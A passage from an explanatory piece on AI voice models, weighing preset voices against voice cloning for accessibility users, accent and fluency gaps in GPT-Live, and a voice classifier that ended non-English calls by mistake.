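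Some people who use communication devices have never had a speaking voice to copy. Livox, another Voice Engine partner, makes an app for people who can't speak, and used the model to offer them distinctive, natural voices that stayed the same across languages. A larger set of presets could meet much of this need without letting anyone clone a real person's voice. OpenAI's described voices are also distinctive, but they work only with GPT-Live, which composes its own replies. They therefore don't suit a communication device, which has to say exactly what its user typed.

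Presets also serve some languages and accents badly. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Live may have a "non-native accent or gaps in fluency" in certain languages. HeyGen's pilot suggests that the accent comes partly from the voice sample. A voice recorded by someone from Nairobi might therefore suit the Sheng speakers in Dimagi's pilot better than any of ChatGPT's nine preset voices.

Developers can reduce this drawback by hiring more actors, which takes money but doesn't require them to accept recordings from the public. More actors won't fix poor fluency, though, if the model was trained on too little speech in the language being spoken.

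A classifier may also end calls by mistake for some of the same people, as OpenAI's 2024 classifier did in languages other than English. Someone chatting on a commute can tap the button and start again, but a person who relies on voice because they can't see the screen or hold the phone may need someone else's help to reconnect.
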